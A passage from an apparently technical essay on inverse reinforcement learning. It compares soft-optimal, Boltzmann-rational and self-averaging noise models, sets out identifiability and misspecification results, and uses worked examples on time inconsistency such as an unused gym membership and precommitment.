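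Ziebart and colleagues had defended the equal split. Neither answer is clearly right in every case. If the two overlapping routes differ in ways that drivers care about, having both should attract more traffic to the shared stretch. But if they only pass on different sides of the same warehouse, the second route is a duplicate, like the blue bus in the red bus/blue bus problem, and adding it should not attract more traffic.

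### Counting menu size against a state

Fudenberg and Strzalecki's remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the number of options n. With β = 1, the value of a state becomes

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) − κ log n

where κ measures the agent's aversion to choice. The penalty is the same for every option within a state, so it does not affect what the agent picks there. It only affects how keen the agent is to reach the state. The table gives the value of Go for different sets of later options:

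| Options after Go | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A and B | 2.13 | 1.78 | 1.43 |
| A and a copy of A | 2.69 | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| A, a copy of A, and B | 2.76 | 2.21 | 1.66 |

Setting κ = 0 gives the usual soft value, and the agent welcomes every new option. When κ = 1, accuracy is penalised, and the agent welcomes a new option only if it would choose that option more often than a uniform random pick would. In this example, the agent prefers A alone to having both A and B for any κ above 0.18.

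With a κ of 1, adding a copy of A to a menu that contains only A also correctly adds no value. But adding the copy to a menu of A and B still raises the menu's value from 1.43 to 1.66, because a larger share of the options is now good. Fudenberg and Strzalecki keep the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so their model can penalise extra options but treats a duplicate like any other option.

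To measure κ, an observer needs to see people choose between menus as well as from them. Fudenberg and Strzalecki give the example of a magazine reader who can subscribe or decide on each issue separately, at the same price. A reader who would skip one issue in four should favour the subscription only if κ is above 0.42. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, likewise find that the two kinds of choice together identify probabilities and strengths of preference.

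Ordinary records of behaviour are less helpful, because the observer can explain an aversion to large menus as a dislike of the action that leads to them. Lowering the reward for Go by κ log 2 has the same effect on the choice between Stop and Go as the penalty. The observer can tell these two explanations apart only by knowing something about the reward for Go itself.

Knies and colleagues fitted a version of the model to GPS records of trips and concluded that drivers are averse to choice. In their model, a new road can leave drivers worse off even without congestion. But in the three-route example, setting κ to 1 also produces the split of 50%, 25% and 25%, so a positive estimate of κ may partly reflect overlapping routes instead of a dislike of choosing. In 2015, Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how commonly people prefer larger or smaller menus, or earlier or later decisions.

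### When is entropy only a device for prediction?

A defender of maximum-entropy methods can reply that using them doesn't require accepting any of this psychology, because their guarantee concerns only worst-case prediction error. On this view, the entropy of the later choice measures the observer's ignorance and need not be something the demonstrator enjoys.

This defence works if the observer only wants to predict behaviour in the setting that produced the records, because fitting can then compensate for a badly drawn map. The earlier records had 35 endings at Stop, 57 at A and 8 at B. If the observer's map splits A into two identical lanes that drivers use equally, the fitted model still predicts those totals.

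The inferred reward does change. With B's weight fixed at 0, A's weight falls from 2 to 1.31 because each lane now gets only half of A's trips, while Stop's weight remains 1.5. The observer therefore concludes that the driver prefers A to Stop when using the original map, but Stop to A when using the new one. This reversal matters for advising the driver but not for forecasting traffic.

The defence also fails when the environment changes. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) derives a similar choice rule for an agent for whom information about the state of the world is costly. The rule is softmax with an added predisposition towards actions that the agent usually finds worth taking. When conditions change slowly, the agent tends to repeat its last action because checking for changes is costly. An economist who fits the standard model will see what looks like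 a fixed switching cost, and will correctly predict the agent's behaviour as long as the problem stays the same. If the payoffs change, the predisposition changes too, so the economist's predictions fail.

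## How does the inferred reward change with the noise model?

An observer who is wrong about the demonstrator's later self will usually be wrong about the reward too. We can calculate the size of the error in a small example, so we use the Stop/Go problem again, with A worth 2, B worth 0, and β and γ both 1.

### One junction, three values

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a well-known version of the Boltzmann-rational model. It starts with a prior probability for every reward function and updates it on each action an expert takes. It assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the optimal action value and α, which corresponds to β, represents the observer's confidence that the expert chooses well.

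They also assume that the expert chooses in the same way over time, yet Q* is calculated as if the later self were hard-optimal and made no mistakes. Under Q*, Go is worth 2.00.

The other two values appeared earlier. The value is 1.76 for a self-averaging demonstrator, who expects to pick B 12% of the time and subtracts the resulting loss, and 2.13 for a soft-optimal demonstrator, who also adds the entropy of the choice.

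If the demonstrator stops half the time, Stop and Go must be equally valuable, so Stop is worth 2.00, 1.76 or 2.13, depending on which later self the observer assumes. All three observers agree about A and B, because no later choice follows the choice between them.

The table shows what happens when Stop is really worth 1.5 and the observer may have the wrong model:

| Demonstrator's later self | Chooses Stop | Stop's value if observer assumes hard-optimal | If observer assumes self-averaging | If observer assumes soft-optimal |
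|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-optimal | 38% | 1.50 | 1.26 | 1.63 |
| Self-averaging | 43% | 1.74 | 1.50 | 1.87 |
| Soft-optimal | 35% | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.50 |

The errors here are modest. The largest is 0.37, the entropy of the choice between A and B.

Ramachandran and Amir's tests don't help much in choosing between the columns, because they did not compare different assumptions about the later self. The tests used random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two simulated imperfect experts, one that had not quite finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered rewards considerably more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes perfect choice, so there is good reason to include noise.

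### A forecast of mistakes can confirm itself

If the noise represents mistakes, self-averaging looks like the most sensible of the three models, because the demonstrator foresees its errors and regrets them. But the model sometimes doesn't determine what the demonstrator will do.

Imagine someone who can quit a job for a reward of 0, or work one more day for 0.2 and face the same choice tomorrow. Let γ be 0.98 and β be 1. If u is the value of working today, the chance of working tomorrow is 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and a self-averaging worker's forecast must satisfy

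u = 0.2 + 0.98 · u / (1 + exp(−u))

There are three solutions: u = 9.98, 2.99 and 0.52. The person works on more than 99.99% of days at the highest and only 63% at the lowest. Each forecast is correct if the person believes it, because someone who expects to keep working has a lot to lose by quitting and seldom quits by mistake, while someone who expects to quit soon anyway has little to lose and quits often. The hard-optimal and soft-optimal models each have a single solution here, at about 10.

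In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) gave what they believed was the first published example of this problem. In their two-state example, with γ = 0.98 and β = 16.55, a standard learning algorithm never converged because it kept moving back and forth between two solutions.

Self-averaging can amplify a change in value. Raising A by 0.1, from 2 to 2.1, raises the self-averaging value of Go by 0.109, because A is worth more and the later self also picks it more often. The maximum and the log-sum-exp never rise by more than the largest rise among the options, so with γ below 1, any two forecasts get closer at every step and converge to a single forecast.

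Multiple solutions do not prevent inference from a fully known policy, because the observer can put the observed probabilities straight into the average. They cause trouble when an observer who has inferred the right reward tries to predict behaviour in a new setting and finds two answers.

Asadi and Littman's remedy, which they call mellowmax, replaces the average with

(1/β) log( (1/n) Σ exp(βQ(s, a)) )

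for n options. The factor 1/n removes the bonus for having more options, and there is always a single solution. At the junction it gives Go a value of 1.43, the same as Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model with κ = 1. Asadi and Littman then adjust the inverse temperature separately in each state, so that the agent's expected action value equals this number exactly. At the junction, this agent would pick A only 72% of the time.

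*Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) compares these rules and finds that the self-averaging value approaches the maximum faster than mellowmax does as β rises. For example, when β is 2 and the maximum is 2, the self-averaging value is 1.96 and the mellowmax value is 1.66. So for a fairly careful demonstrator, it makes little difference whether the observer assumes a hard-optimal or a self-averaging later self.

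### Ten options worth nothing

The three observers disagree much more when there are many similar later options. Suppose Go leads to ten options worth 0 each, and Stop is worth 1. Stopping therefore collects more reward.

A soft-optimal demonstrator nevertheless values Go at log 10, or 2.30, and stops only 21% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational observer values Go at 0, because the best of the ten options is worth 0. To explain why the demonstrator stops so rarely, it must conclude that Stop is worth −1.30, which reverses the true preference. A self-averaging observer makes the same mistake, since the average of ten zeros is also 0.

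The error can also go in the opposite direction. If Stop is worth −1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator stops 27% of the time, and an observer who assumes the demonstrator is soft-optimal infers that Stop is worth 1.30.

When a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses between Stop and a branch with n worthless options, an observer who assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational wrongly infers that the branch is better whenever Stop's true value is between 0 and (log n)/β. If Stop is worth 1 and β is 1, three options are enough to cause this error. If β is 5, even ten options add only 0.46 to the soft value of the branch, so the observer correctly ranks Stop higher.

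As with closing the right turn at the junction, how much harm the resulting advice does depends on whether the later choices reflect passing tastes or errors. If they are errors, the demonstrator loses 1 unit of reward each time the observer recommends Go.

### Reading the gap from the observed policy

We can calculate the disagreement between the observers in any decision process from the observed policy alone. Softmax lets an observer turn probabilities back into action values, apart from a constant c(s) for each state:

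Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + c(s)

Give all three observers the same constants, and therefore the same action values. Each then subtracts the discounted continuation value to find the immediate reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[ V(s′) ]

They disagree only about V. The likeliest action has the highest action value, and the soft value exceeds the value of any action by −1/β times the log of its probability. Writing π_max(s) for the probability of the likeliest action in s, we get

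V_soft(s) − V_hard(s) = −(1/β) log π_max(s)

The soft value also exceeds the self-averaging value by the entropy term, as the earlier identity showed:

V_soft(s) − V_avg(s) = (1/β) H(π(· | s))

An observer who puts a lower value on the future has to explain the same choice with a higher immediate reward, so

R_hard(s, a) − R_soft(s, a) = (γ/β) E[ −log π_max(s′) ]

R_avg(s, a) − R_soft(s, a) = (γ/β) E[ H(π(· | s′)) ]

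At the junction these gaps are 0.13 and 0.37. They appear here as extra reward for Go, whereas the table kept Go's own reward at 0 and lowered the value of Stop, but both adjustments explain the same choices. With ten equally likely options, both gaps are 2.30.

The entropy is never smaller than −log π_max, so the self-averaging observer always infers the highest immediate rewards and the soft-optimal observer the lowest. For a step that leads to n options, neither gap can exceed (γ/β) log n. If the demonstrator picks one of two actions 99% of the time and β = 1, the gaps before discounting are only 0.01 and 0.06. The choice of model therefore matters little when the observed behaviour is nearly deterministic everywhere.

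We need potential shaping to interpret the gaps. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where the potential Φ assigns any number to each state. When the agent leaves a state, it loses what it gained by entering, so shaping shifts every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

Let g(s) be either difference in V. The gap in reward is then γE[g(s′)], which depends on where the action leads. Shaping with Φ = −g adds g(s) − γE[g(s′)], which reduces the gap to g(s). Up to this shaping, the Boltzmann-rational and self-averaging observers therefore infer the soft-optimal observer's reward function plus a bonus for every step spent in a state where behaviour is random.

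If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, this bonus is all or part of the entropy term, which the other observers have mistaken for a reward for being in that place. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the soft-optimal observer makes the opposite mistake and infers, for example, that a driver who wavers at every roundabout dislikes roundabouts. The mistake is harmless if behaviour is equally random everywhere and every path has the same length, because the total bonus is then the same for all paths.

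### Why fit cannot settle the matter

With unrestricted rewards, we cannot choose among the three models by fitting each to the record and keeping the one that fits best.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. They prove that exactly one reward function makes a soft-optimal demonstrator follow that policy and have v as its soft value:

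R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[ v(s′) ]

We can check this by adding γE[v(s′)] to both sides, which gives an action value of (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of this over actions is v(s), because the probabilities add up to 1. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution for γ below 1, so v must be the soft value.

The other two models are just as flexible. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) notes that any policy of this kind is the softmax of some set of action values, and that any set of action values corresponds to some reward function. To find that reward, the observer subtracts the maximum continuation value from each action value under the Boltzmann-rational model, and the averaged continuation value under the self-averaging model. All three models can therefore reproduce the policy exactly and give the record the same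 likelihood, however long the record is.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this result for a single expert and considers what a second expert with a different discount rate or different transition probabilities could add.

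Setting v to 0 everywhere gives an especially awkward reward function, in which each action's reward is the log of its probability. For the soft-optimal driver with Stop worth 1.5, the rewards become −1.05 for Stop, −0.43 for Go, −0.13 for A and −2.13 for B. A driver with these rewards behaves exactly like the original one, but chooses Go without regard to what comes later, because the soft value of reaching the junction is now 0. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

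If observers restrict the rewards, as Ziebart and colleagues did when they built taxi drivers' rewards from features of the roads, they can compare how well the models fit the behavior. But this comparison tests the model of the later self and the list of features together, so a different list might change which model fits best.

A Bayesian observer faces a similar difficulty. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours negligible rewards in most states, which suits many practical problems. With this prior, an observer could prefer whichever model explains the record with fewer rewards, but that preference would come from the prior rather than the driver's behaviour.

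Changing the environment is more informative. Cao and colleagues show that observing a soft-optimal demonstrator under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant. Such changes can also expose a wrong model. Suppose nine of the ten worthless options disappear. The soft-optimal demonstrator, for whom Stop is worth 1, now stops 73% of the time instead of 21%. The Boltzmann-rational observer still predicts 21%, because this observer thinks that Stop is worth −1.30 and that the nine options never mattered.

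### What each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) study how far a demonstrator can depart from the observer's model before the observer infers the wrong reward. They assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Their looser standard for success is that the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stricter standard is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

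They prove that two reward functions meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Their Theorems 3.1 to 3.4 then give the following results:

| Observer's model | Demonstrators who yield the right optimal policies | Demonstrators who yield the right ranking of all policies |
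|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Only those who fit the model exactly and reveal every optimal action | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any who sometimes take every action and take the optimal ones most often | Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy, with any β |

The perfect-choice model does badly because optimal actions contain little information about the reward. A driver who always picks A over B may value A at 2 or at 200, and these values can imply different rankings of policies that mix A, B and Stop.

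The Boltzmann-rational model does best by the looser standard. An observer using it treats the most likely action in each state as the best one, which is correct for a wide range of demonstrators. For example, it is correct for someone who takes the best of four actions 40% of the time and each of the other three more than 0% but less than 40% of the time.

Soft-optimal demonstrators need not meet this condition. In the ten-option example, Go was more likely even though Stop was worth more. Self-averaging demonstrators can also violate it. If Stop is worth 1.9 and Go leads to A and B, a self-averaging driver values Go at 1.76 and stops 53% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational observer infers that Stop is worth 2.14, more than A, although it is actually worth less. Stopping is the better choice for a driver who will take the wrong turn 12% of the time, and is suboptimal only for one who makes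 no mistakes.

Under the stricter standard, both noisy models are robust only to a wrong β. An observer with the right reward features, the right map and unlimited data can still rank policies incorrectly just by using the wrong model of the later self.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions that misleads the observer is enough to show a model is not robust to a mistake, even if the observer would do well with most others. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

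### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 3.7) that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong γ, even by the looser standard, unless actions don't affect the next state. This holds even if the observer has the right noise model.

For example, suppose a demonstrator with a γ of 0.9 can borrow 90 now and repay 100 at the next step. The loan is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0 to this demonstrator, who accepts it half the time because declining is also worth 0. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.91 values the loan at −1 and, seeing it accepted half the time, infers that declining is also worth −1. If the loan is 9,000 and the repayment 10,000, the same 0.01 error in γ makes the inferred value of declining −100.

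The loan is an instance of potential shaping. At a γ of 0.9, adding it to a reward function changes no choices, so behaviour cannot reveal whether it is there. At any other γ it does matter. If we shape a reward function using γ₁ but score paths using γ₂, the extra terms no longer cancel. Apart from a constant, they add

(γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂^t Φ(s_{t+1})

to the score of a path. The potential Φ can be as large as we like, so it can make up for any difference between γ₁ and γ₂, however small.

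Two demonstrators whose rewards differ only by such a loan behave identically, so an observer with the wrong γ cannot tell them apart. But their rewards can have different optimal policies at the observer's γ. When they do, any reward the observer infers must be wrong about at least one of the demonstrators.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they presumed in 2023. They replace the two pass-or-fail standards with a distance between reward functions. They first remove differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, including differences of scale, and then measure how far apart the two functions are. A distance of 0 means the functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite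 ways. A reward function that gives all policies the same value is at a distance of 0.5 from every function that doesn't.

For any two different discount factors, no error bound below 0.5 holds for all reward functions. So in the worst case, the observer does about as badly as one who infers no preferences at all. Skalse and Abate prove the same for an observer who is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities.

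How much this matters in practice depends on what else the observer knows. If no single payment can exceed 10, the largest loan of this kind is 9 against 10, and the loss from the error in γ is only 0.1 on that choice. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, though the observer must then be sure that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

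They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can be as damaging as errors in γ. This holds for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including both of the standard noisy ones. In the simplest case, one demonstrator picks A on 50.1% of mornings and another on 49.9%. Their policies are almost the same, but the distance between their reward functions is 1 because their preferences are opposite. The distance overstates the problem here because it ignores scale. Both demonstrators are nearly indifferent, and with β = 1 the inferred rewards of A and B differ by only 0.004 for each of them.

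### Misjudging how noisy people are

Assuming the wrong β is harmless by both of Skalse and Abate's standards because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If a soft-optimal demonstrator has a β of 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers values of 4 for A and 3 for Stop when the true values are 2 and 1.5, so the ranking is still right. But the observer would make mistakes when comparing how much two people want something, because the more careless person would seem to want it less.

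This tolerance applies to one demonstrator at a time, but observers often pool records from several people who differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a maximum-entropy method that assumes all demonstrators share one reward function and gives each a fixed β, based on how far from optimal they are believed to be.

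A proof using a single choice between two actions shows that the method can favour the wrong action by a wide margin even when one demonstrator is almost perfect. For example, suppose a good demonstrator has a β of 5 and takes the better action 99% of the time, while ten bad ones each have a β of 0.5 and always take the worse action. If the method weights all demonstrators equally, it infers that the worse action is better.

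The problem has only one decision, so the later self does not contribute to this failure. Any positive β implies that a demonstrator takes the better action more often than the worse one. A low β can weaken the evidence from a bad demonstrator, but that evidence still favours whatever the demonstrator does, and enough of it outweighs one good example.

Kim and colleagues propose an alternative that uses no noise model. For each demonstrator, the observer sets an upper limit on how much reward that person loses compared with optimal behaviour, and keeps only the reward functions consistent with all the limits. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller to another part of the grid. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal route fell short of the best possible score under the inferred reward, where 0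 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum-entropy method.

They found a similar difference with a small language model that learned to use arithmetic tools from five demonstrators, each competent with only one tool. The reward their method learned scored a fully correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The maximum-entropy method's reward did so 32% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

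The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which needs limits on each demonstrator's losses that an observer may not know. The grid test also set β to 1 for every demonstrator in the maximum-entropy method, but a better choice of β would not have made that model correct. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a useful portal walks past it every time, whereas a softmax demonstrator with any positive β would choose it more often than any single alternative.

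## Why can random choice noise not absorb time inconsistency?

Time-inconsistent people repeat the same mistake, like the traveller who doesn't know about a portal. The person who planned to wait for the $110 takes the $100 whenever day 30 arrives, for the same reason each time.

Given the state and the action values, softmax errors are independent, so errors in opposite directions tend to balance out over a long record. For any positive β, the better action also remains more likely. Time inconsistency instead biases choices toward immediate reward on every occasion, and the bias can be strong enough to make the worse action more likely. An observer who models only softmax noise must then conclude that the more likely action was the better one, and becomes more certain with each repetition.

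"Worse" here means worse by the person's own ranking when planning ahead. Some people would favor the later self's ranking instead, and an observer who agrees with them has less reason for concern. But the maximum-entropy model assumes that the two selves never disagree, so it can't represent either view.

### Noise can shrink a majority but not reverse it

Columbia University's lecture notes *Time Preferences* describe an experiment with thirsty people. When the choice was between some juice now and twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the smaller amount. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% did.

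Suppose one person made all these choices, with softmax noise and exponential discounting. If p is the probability of taking the smaller amount, the softmax rule gives

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β[ Q(small) − Q(large) ]

Delaying both options by t minutes multiplies their values, and so their difference, by γ^t, which is positive and at most 1. The right-hand side therefore moves towards 0 but keeps its sign, so a share of 60% can fall towards 50% but never below it. No combination of β and γ produces 30%. Hyperbolic discounting can, because it shrinks the two values by different proportions.

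The real figures pool many people, which weakens the test a little. If slightly impatient drinkers move towards 50% while very patient ones don't change, the pooled figure can cross 50% even though no individual's does. An example with a single person avoids this problem.

### A gym membership that goes unused

In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate describe someone who can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying, they can exercise or go home, and if they exercise, they enjoy the benefits one step later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t).

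Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going home is worth 0, so the membership looks worthwhile. At the gym, everything is one step closer, and exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home now looks better.

A naive agent does not expect this. Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann-naive model adds noise to such an agent by applying softmax to action values that assume the later selves will carry out the present plan. With β = 1, the agent buys the membership with probability 0.73 and, once at the gym, exercises with probability 0.27.

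Now give these probabilities to an observer who uses the maximum causal entropy model with γ = 1. The observer has to find b, the reward for buying, and x, the value of exercising together with its benefits. The choice at the gym gives

βx = log(0.27/0.73) = −1

The soft value of being a member is (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), which comes to 0.31/β. The choice to buy then gives

βb + 0.31 = log(0.73/0.27) = 1

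With β = 1, the solution is b = 0.69 and x = −1. The true values, without discounting, are b = −1 and x = +14. The observer therefore infers the wrong sign for both values, even though the model reproduces both probabilities exactly.

| Plan | True value, undiscounted | True value, seen before buying | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and exercise | 13 | 1 | −0.31 |
| Go home at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
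| Buy, then go home | −1 | −1 | 0.69 |

The inferred rewards rank the three plans in reverse order. An assistant who acted on them would sign the person up for a gym and then advise against going.

### Can a different noise level or discount factor help?

The observer might reasonably object that nobody enjoys paying for a gym, and fix b at its true value of −1. β can then be adjusted to fit the purchases. The second equation becomes −β + 0.31 = 1, so β = −0.69. A negative β would mean the person prefers worse actions to better ones, so no valid noise level fits.

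If the model matches the exercise rate exactly, its log-odds of buying are 0.31 − β. Its predicted share of purchases is therefore highest when β is almost 0, and even then it stays below 58%, while the person actually buys 73% of the time. With β = 1, the predicted share is 33%.

Lowering γ lowers the cap, because it reduces the weight on the soft value of membership. The log-odds become 0.31γ − β, so with γ = 0.5 the cap falls from 58% to 54%. To reach 73%, γ would have to exceed 3.2, meaning that rewards would more than triple in importance with every step of delay.

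Even when all the true rewards are known, the exponential model still needs a different discount factor to explain each choice. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, exercise is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and the model correctly predicts that 27% of visits end in exercise, but it predicts a purchase rate of only 30%. With γ at about 0.64, the model gets the purchase rate right but predicts that the member exercises on 96% of visits instead of 27%.

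The other two noise models cannot explain this behavior either. Since the member usually goes home, both models must give exercise a negative value. In the Boltzmann-rational model, membership is then worth nothing, because a member's best option is to go home. In the self-averaging model, membership has a negative value, because the member will sometimes exercise by mistake. In both models, someone who has to pay 1 for a membership therefore buys it less than half the time.

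If the observer lets β differ between the two choices, the maximum-entropy model can fit again, but the inferred preference gets worse. The soft value of membership must exceed its price, which requires a β below 0.31 at the gym and therefore a value below −3.2 for exercise. If β is 0.1 at the gym, for example, exercise is worth −10. The member loses 2.7 on average by sometimes exercising and gains 5.8 from the entropy of the choice. The model thus implies that the person hates exercise and buys the membership for the randomness of the choice it offers.

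### More data makes the observer surer of the wrong answer

Suppose the observer takes β to be 1 and considers just two possibilities, that exercise is worth 1 to a person at the gym or that it is worth −1. Each trip home multiplies the odds in favour of −1 by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each exercise session divides them by the same factor. The odds are about 55 to 1 after ten visits with seven trips home, and about 10²⁰ to 1 after 100 visits with 73.

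This is the right way to treat random slips. If exercise were worth 1 and the trips home were softmax errors, those trips would make up 27% of the record, and the observer would reach the truth just as quickly by the same arithmetic. A long record removes random errors because they partly cancel, but it does not remove an error that recurs for the same reason on every visit.

The difference is hard to see in a short record. An observer who doesn't know β and believes that the member likes exercise can attribute three sessions in ten visits to very high noise. A fair coin would give three or fewer heads in ten tosses 17% of the time. But it would give 27 or fewer heads in 100 tosses less than once in 100,000 tries, so an observer who sees only 27 sessions in 100 visits has to give up the belief.

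In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) simulated a similar case. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can wait or work, with a penalty of 1 for working. Finishing earns a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with the delay. She waits until the last possible day.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers inferring R. The first assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. After six days, it was very confident that R was less than the cost of the work, meaning that Alice didn't care about the task. When she finally did the task, the estimate of R jumped back to about where it had started, because only a high level of noise could explain the whole sequence. The second observer also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and never became confident that Alice didn't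 care.

The first observer is confident because six waits in a row are much more likely if Alice doesn't care about the task. If the task is worth doing, working today is slightly better than waiting, so a noisy Alice who expects a hard-optimal or self-averaging later self has a less than 1 in 2 chance of waiting each day and a less than 1 in 64 chance of waiting six times in a row. A careful Alice who doesn't care about the task waits almost every time.

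This result would change considerably if the later self were soft-optimal. The maximum-entropy model treats the nine possible working days as nine paths with almost the same reward. An Alice who cares a great deal picks each day with a probability of about 1/9, so she waits through the first six days about one time in three. Six days of waiting therefore favour indifference by only about 3 to 1. If she works on the last day, the observer takes it as evidence that she cares. The example is therefore good evidence against the other two noise models, but not against the maximum-entropy one.

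The entropy bonus helps only because Alice procrastinates once. Suppose she leaves ten papers in a row to the last day. A model that spreads her work evenly over nine days gives this pattern a probability of at most 1 in 3.5 billion. If the observer can adjust the penalty for delay, the obvious fix is to turn it into a reward and conclude that Alice likes to finish late.

### The error model decides what counts as a preference

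Christiano (2015) makes the general argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable account of what that person wants. Christiano thinks this problem is still wide open, because humans "are not rational agents with some noise on top".

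Even a perfect prediction of human behaviour only allows a machine to imitate that behaviour. To help someone do better than they already do, the observer has to decide which of their actions are mistakes, and the data don't label them. The observer decides this through the error model, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. In the gym example, the observer knew the exact probability of every action, but the softmax rule still implied that the person wanted to go home, because that was what they did most often.

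Christiano even doubts that a full model of human imperfection is any easier to write down than a full model of human behaviour. That may be too pessimistic for particular biases. Evans and colleagues give the agent a specific bias and infer its strength together with the agent's preferences. They test this approach on choices between restaurants. But they agree with Christiano about unstructured noise. If a bias repeatedly stops someone from choosing a preferred option, an observer who treats the failures as random may conclude that the person never preferred it.

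### Paying to have fewer options

Softmax noise also can't explain why time-inconsistent people sometimes pay to remove their own options. The classic case is precommitment as Strotz described it.

Suppose a soft-optimal agent can keep its whole menu of later options, or pay a price c to remove some of them. With γ = 1, the softmax rule gives the odds of paying as

exp( β(V_kept − c − V_all) ) = [ Σ_kept exp(βQ) / Σ_all exp(βQ) ] · exp(−βc)

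The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the later self would have chosen one of the kept options anyway. Both this probability and exp(−βc) are always less than 1, so the odds of paying are below 1 and the agent pays less than half the time, whatever β is and however bad the removed options are. The odds are below 1 even when removal is free.

At the junction, the left turn is worth 2, the right turn is worth 0, and removing the right turn lowers the driver's reward by 0.1. With β = 1, the odds that the driver removes it are 0.88 × 0.90, or 0.80, which is a probability of 44%. No other β raises this probability above about 45%.

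Now suppose the gym offers new members a contract, at an extra cost of 0.5, that rules out going home without exercising. Before the visit, exercise and its benefits are worth −8 + 10 = 2, so membership with the contract adds 1.5. A sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts its later choices, expects to exercise only 27% of the time without the contract when β = 1, so membership without the contract adds only 0.54. This agent buys the contract 72% of the time. With β = 5, it would almost never exercise without the contract, and it buys the contract more than 99.9% of the time. A naive agent expects to exercise anyway, so it sees no benefit in paying 0.5 for the contract. It buys the contract 38% of the time with β = 1 and 8% with β = 5.

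### Other reasons to give up an option

A self-averaging agent may also pay to remove an option because it expects to choose that option by mistake. In *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, Ke (2018) derives such a model from assumptions about how an agent chooses a menu and then an option from it. The central assumption is that the agent treats a menu exactly like a lottery that yields each option with the probability that the agent would choose it from the menu. Ke's agent knows how often it errs but can't stop erring.

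Under self-averaging, improving a bad option can make the whole menu worse. Raising B's value from −2 to 0 lowers the value of the choice between A and B from 1.93 to 1.76, because the agent mistakenly chooses B more often.

So paying to remove an option does not by itself show time inconsistency. But a self-averaging agent does not remove bad options very reliably. Let z be β times the difference in value between one good option and one bad one. The log-odds of accepting a free removal of the bad option are then z/(1 + exp(z)), which never exceed 0.28, so the agent accepts at most 57% of the time. The rate stays low because an agent that rarely makes mistakes gains little from the removal, and one that often makes mistakes hardly responds to the gain. The maximum can be higher when there are more bad options to remove, and is 75% with nine equally bad ones. Someone who pays to remove a single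 temptation nearly every time probably has a reason other than avoiding random mistakes.

A soft-optimal agent can also appear to commit itself when it is only deciding early. Frick and colleagues point out that a widely used form of utility shock can make extra options look harmful. In the earlier example of two equally good prizes, the agent gives up the later choice 52% of the time, because it has two ways to decide now and only one way to wait. A fair test must therefore offer one way to give up the options and one way to keep them.

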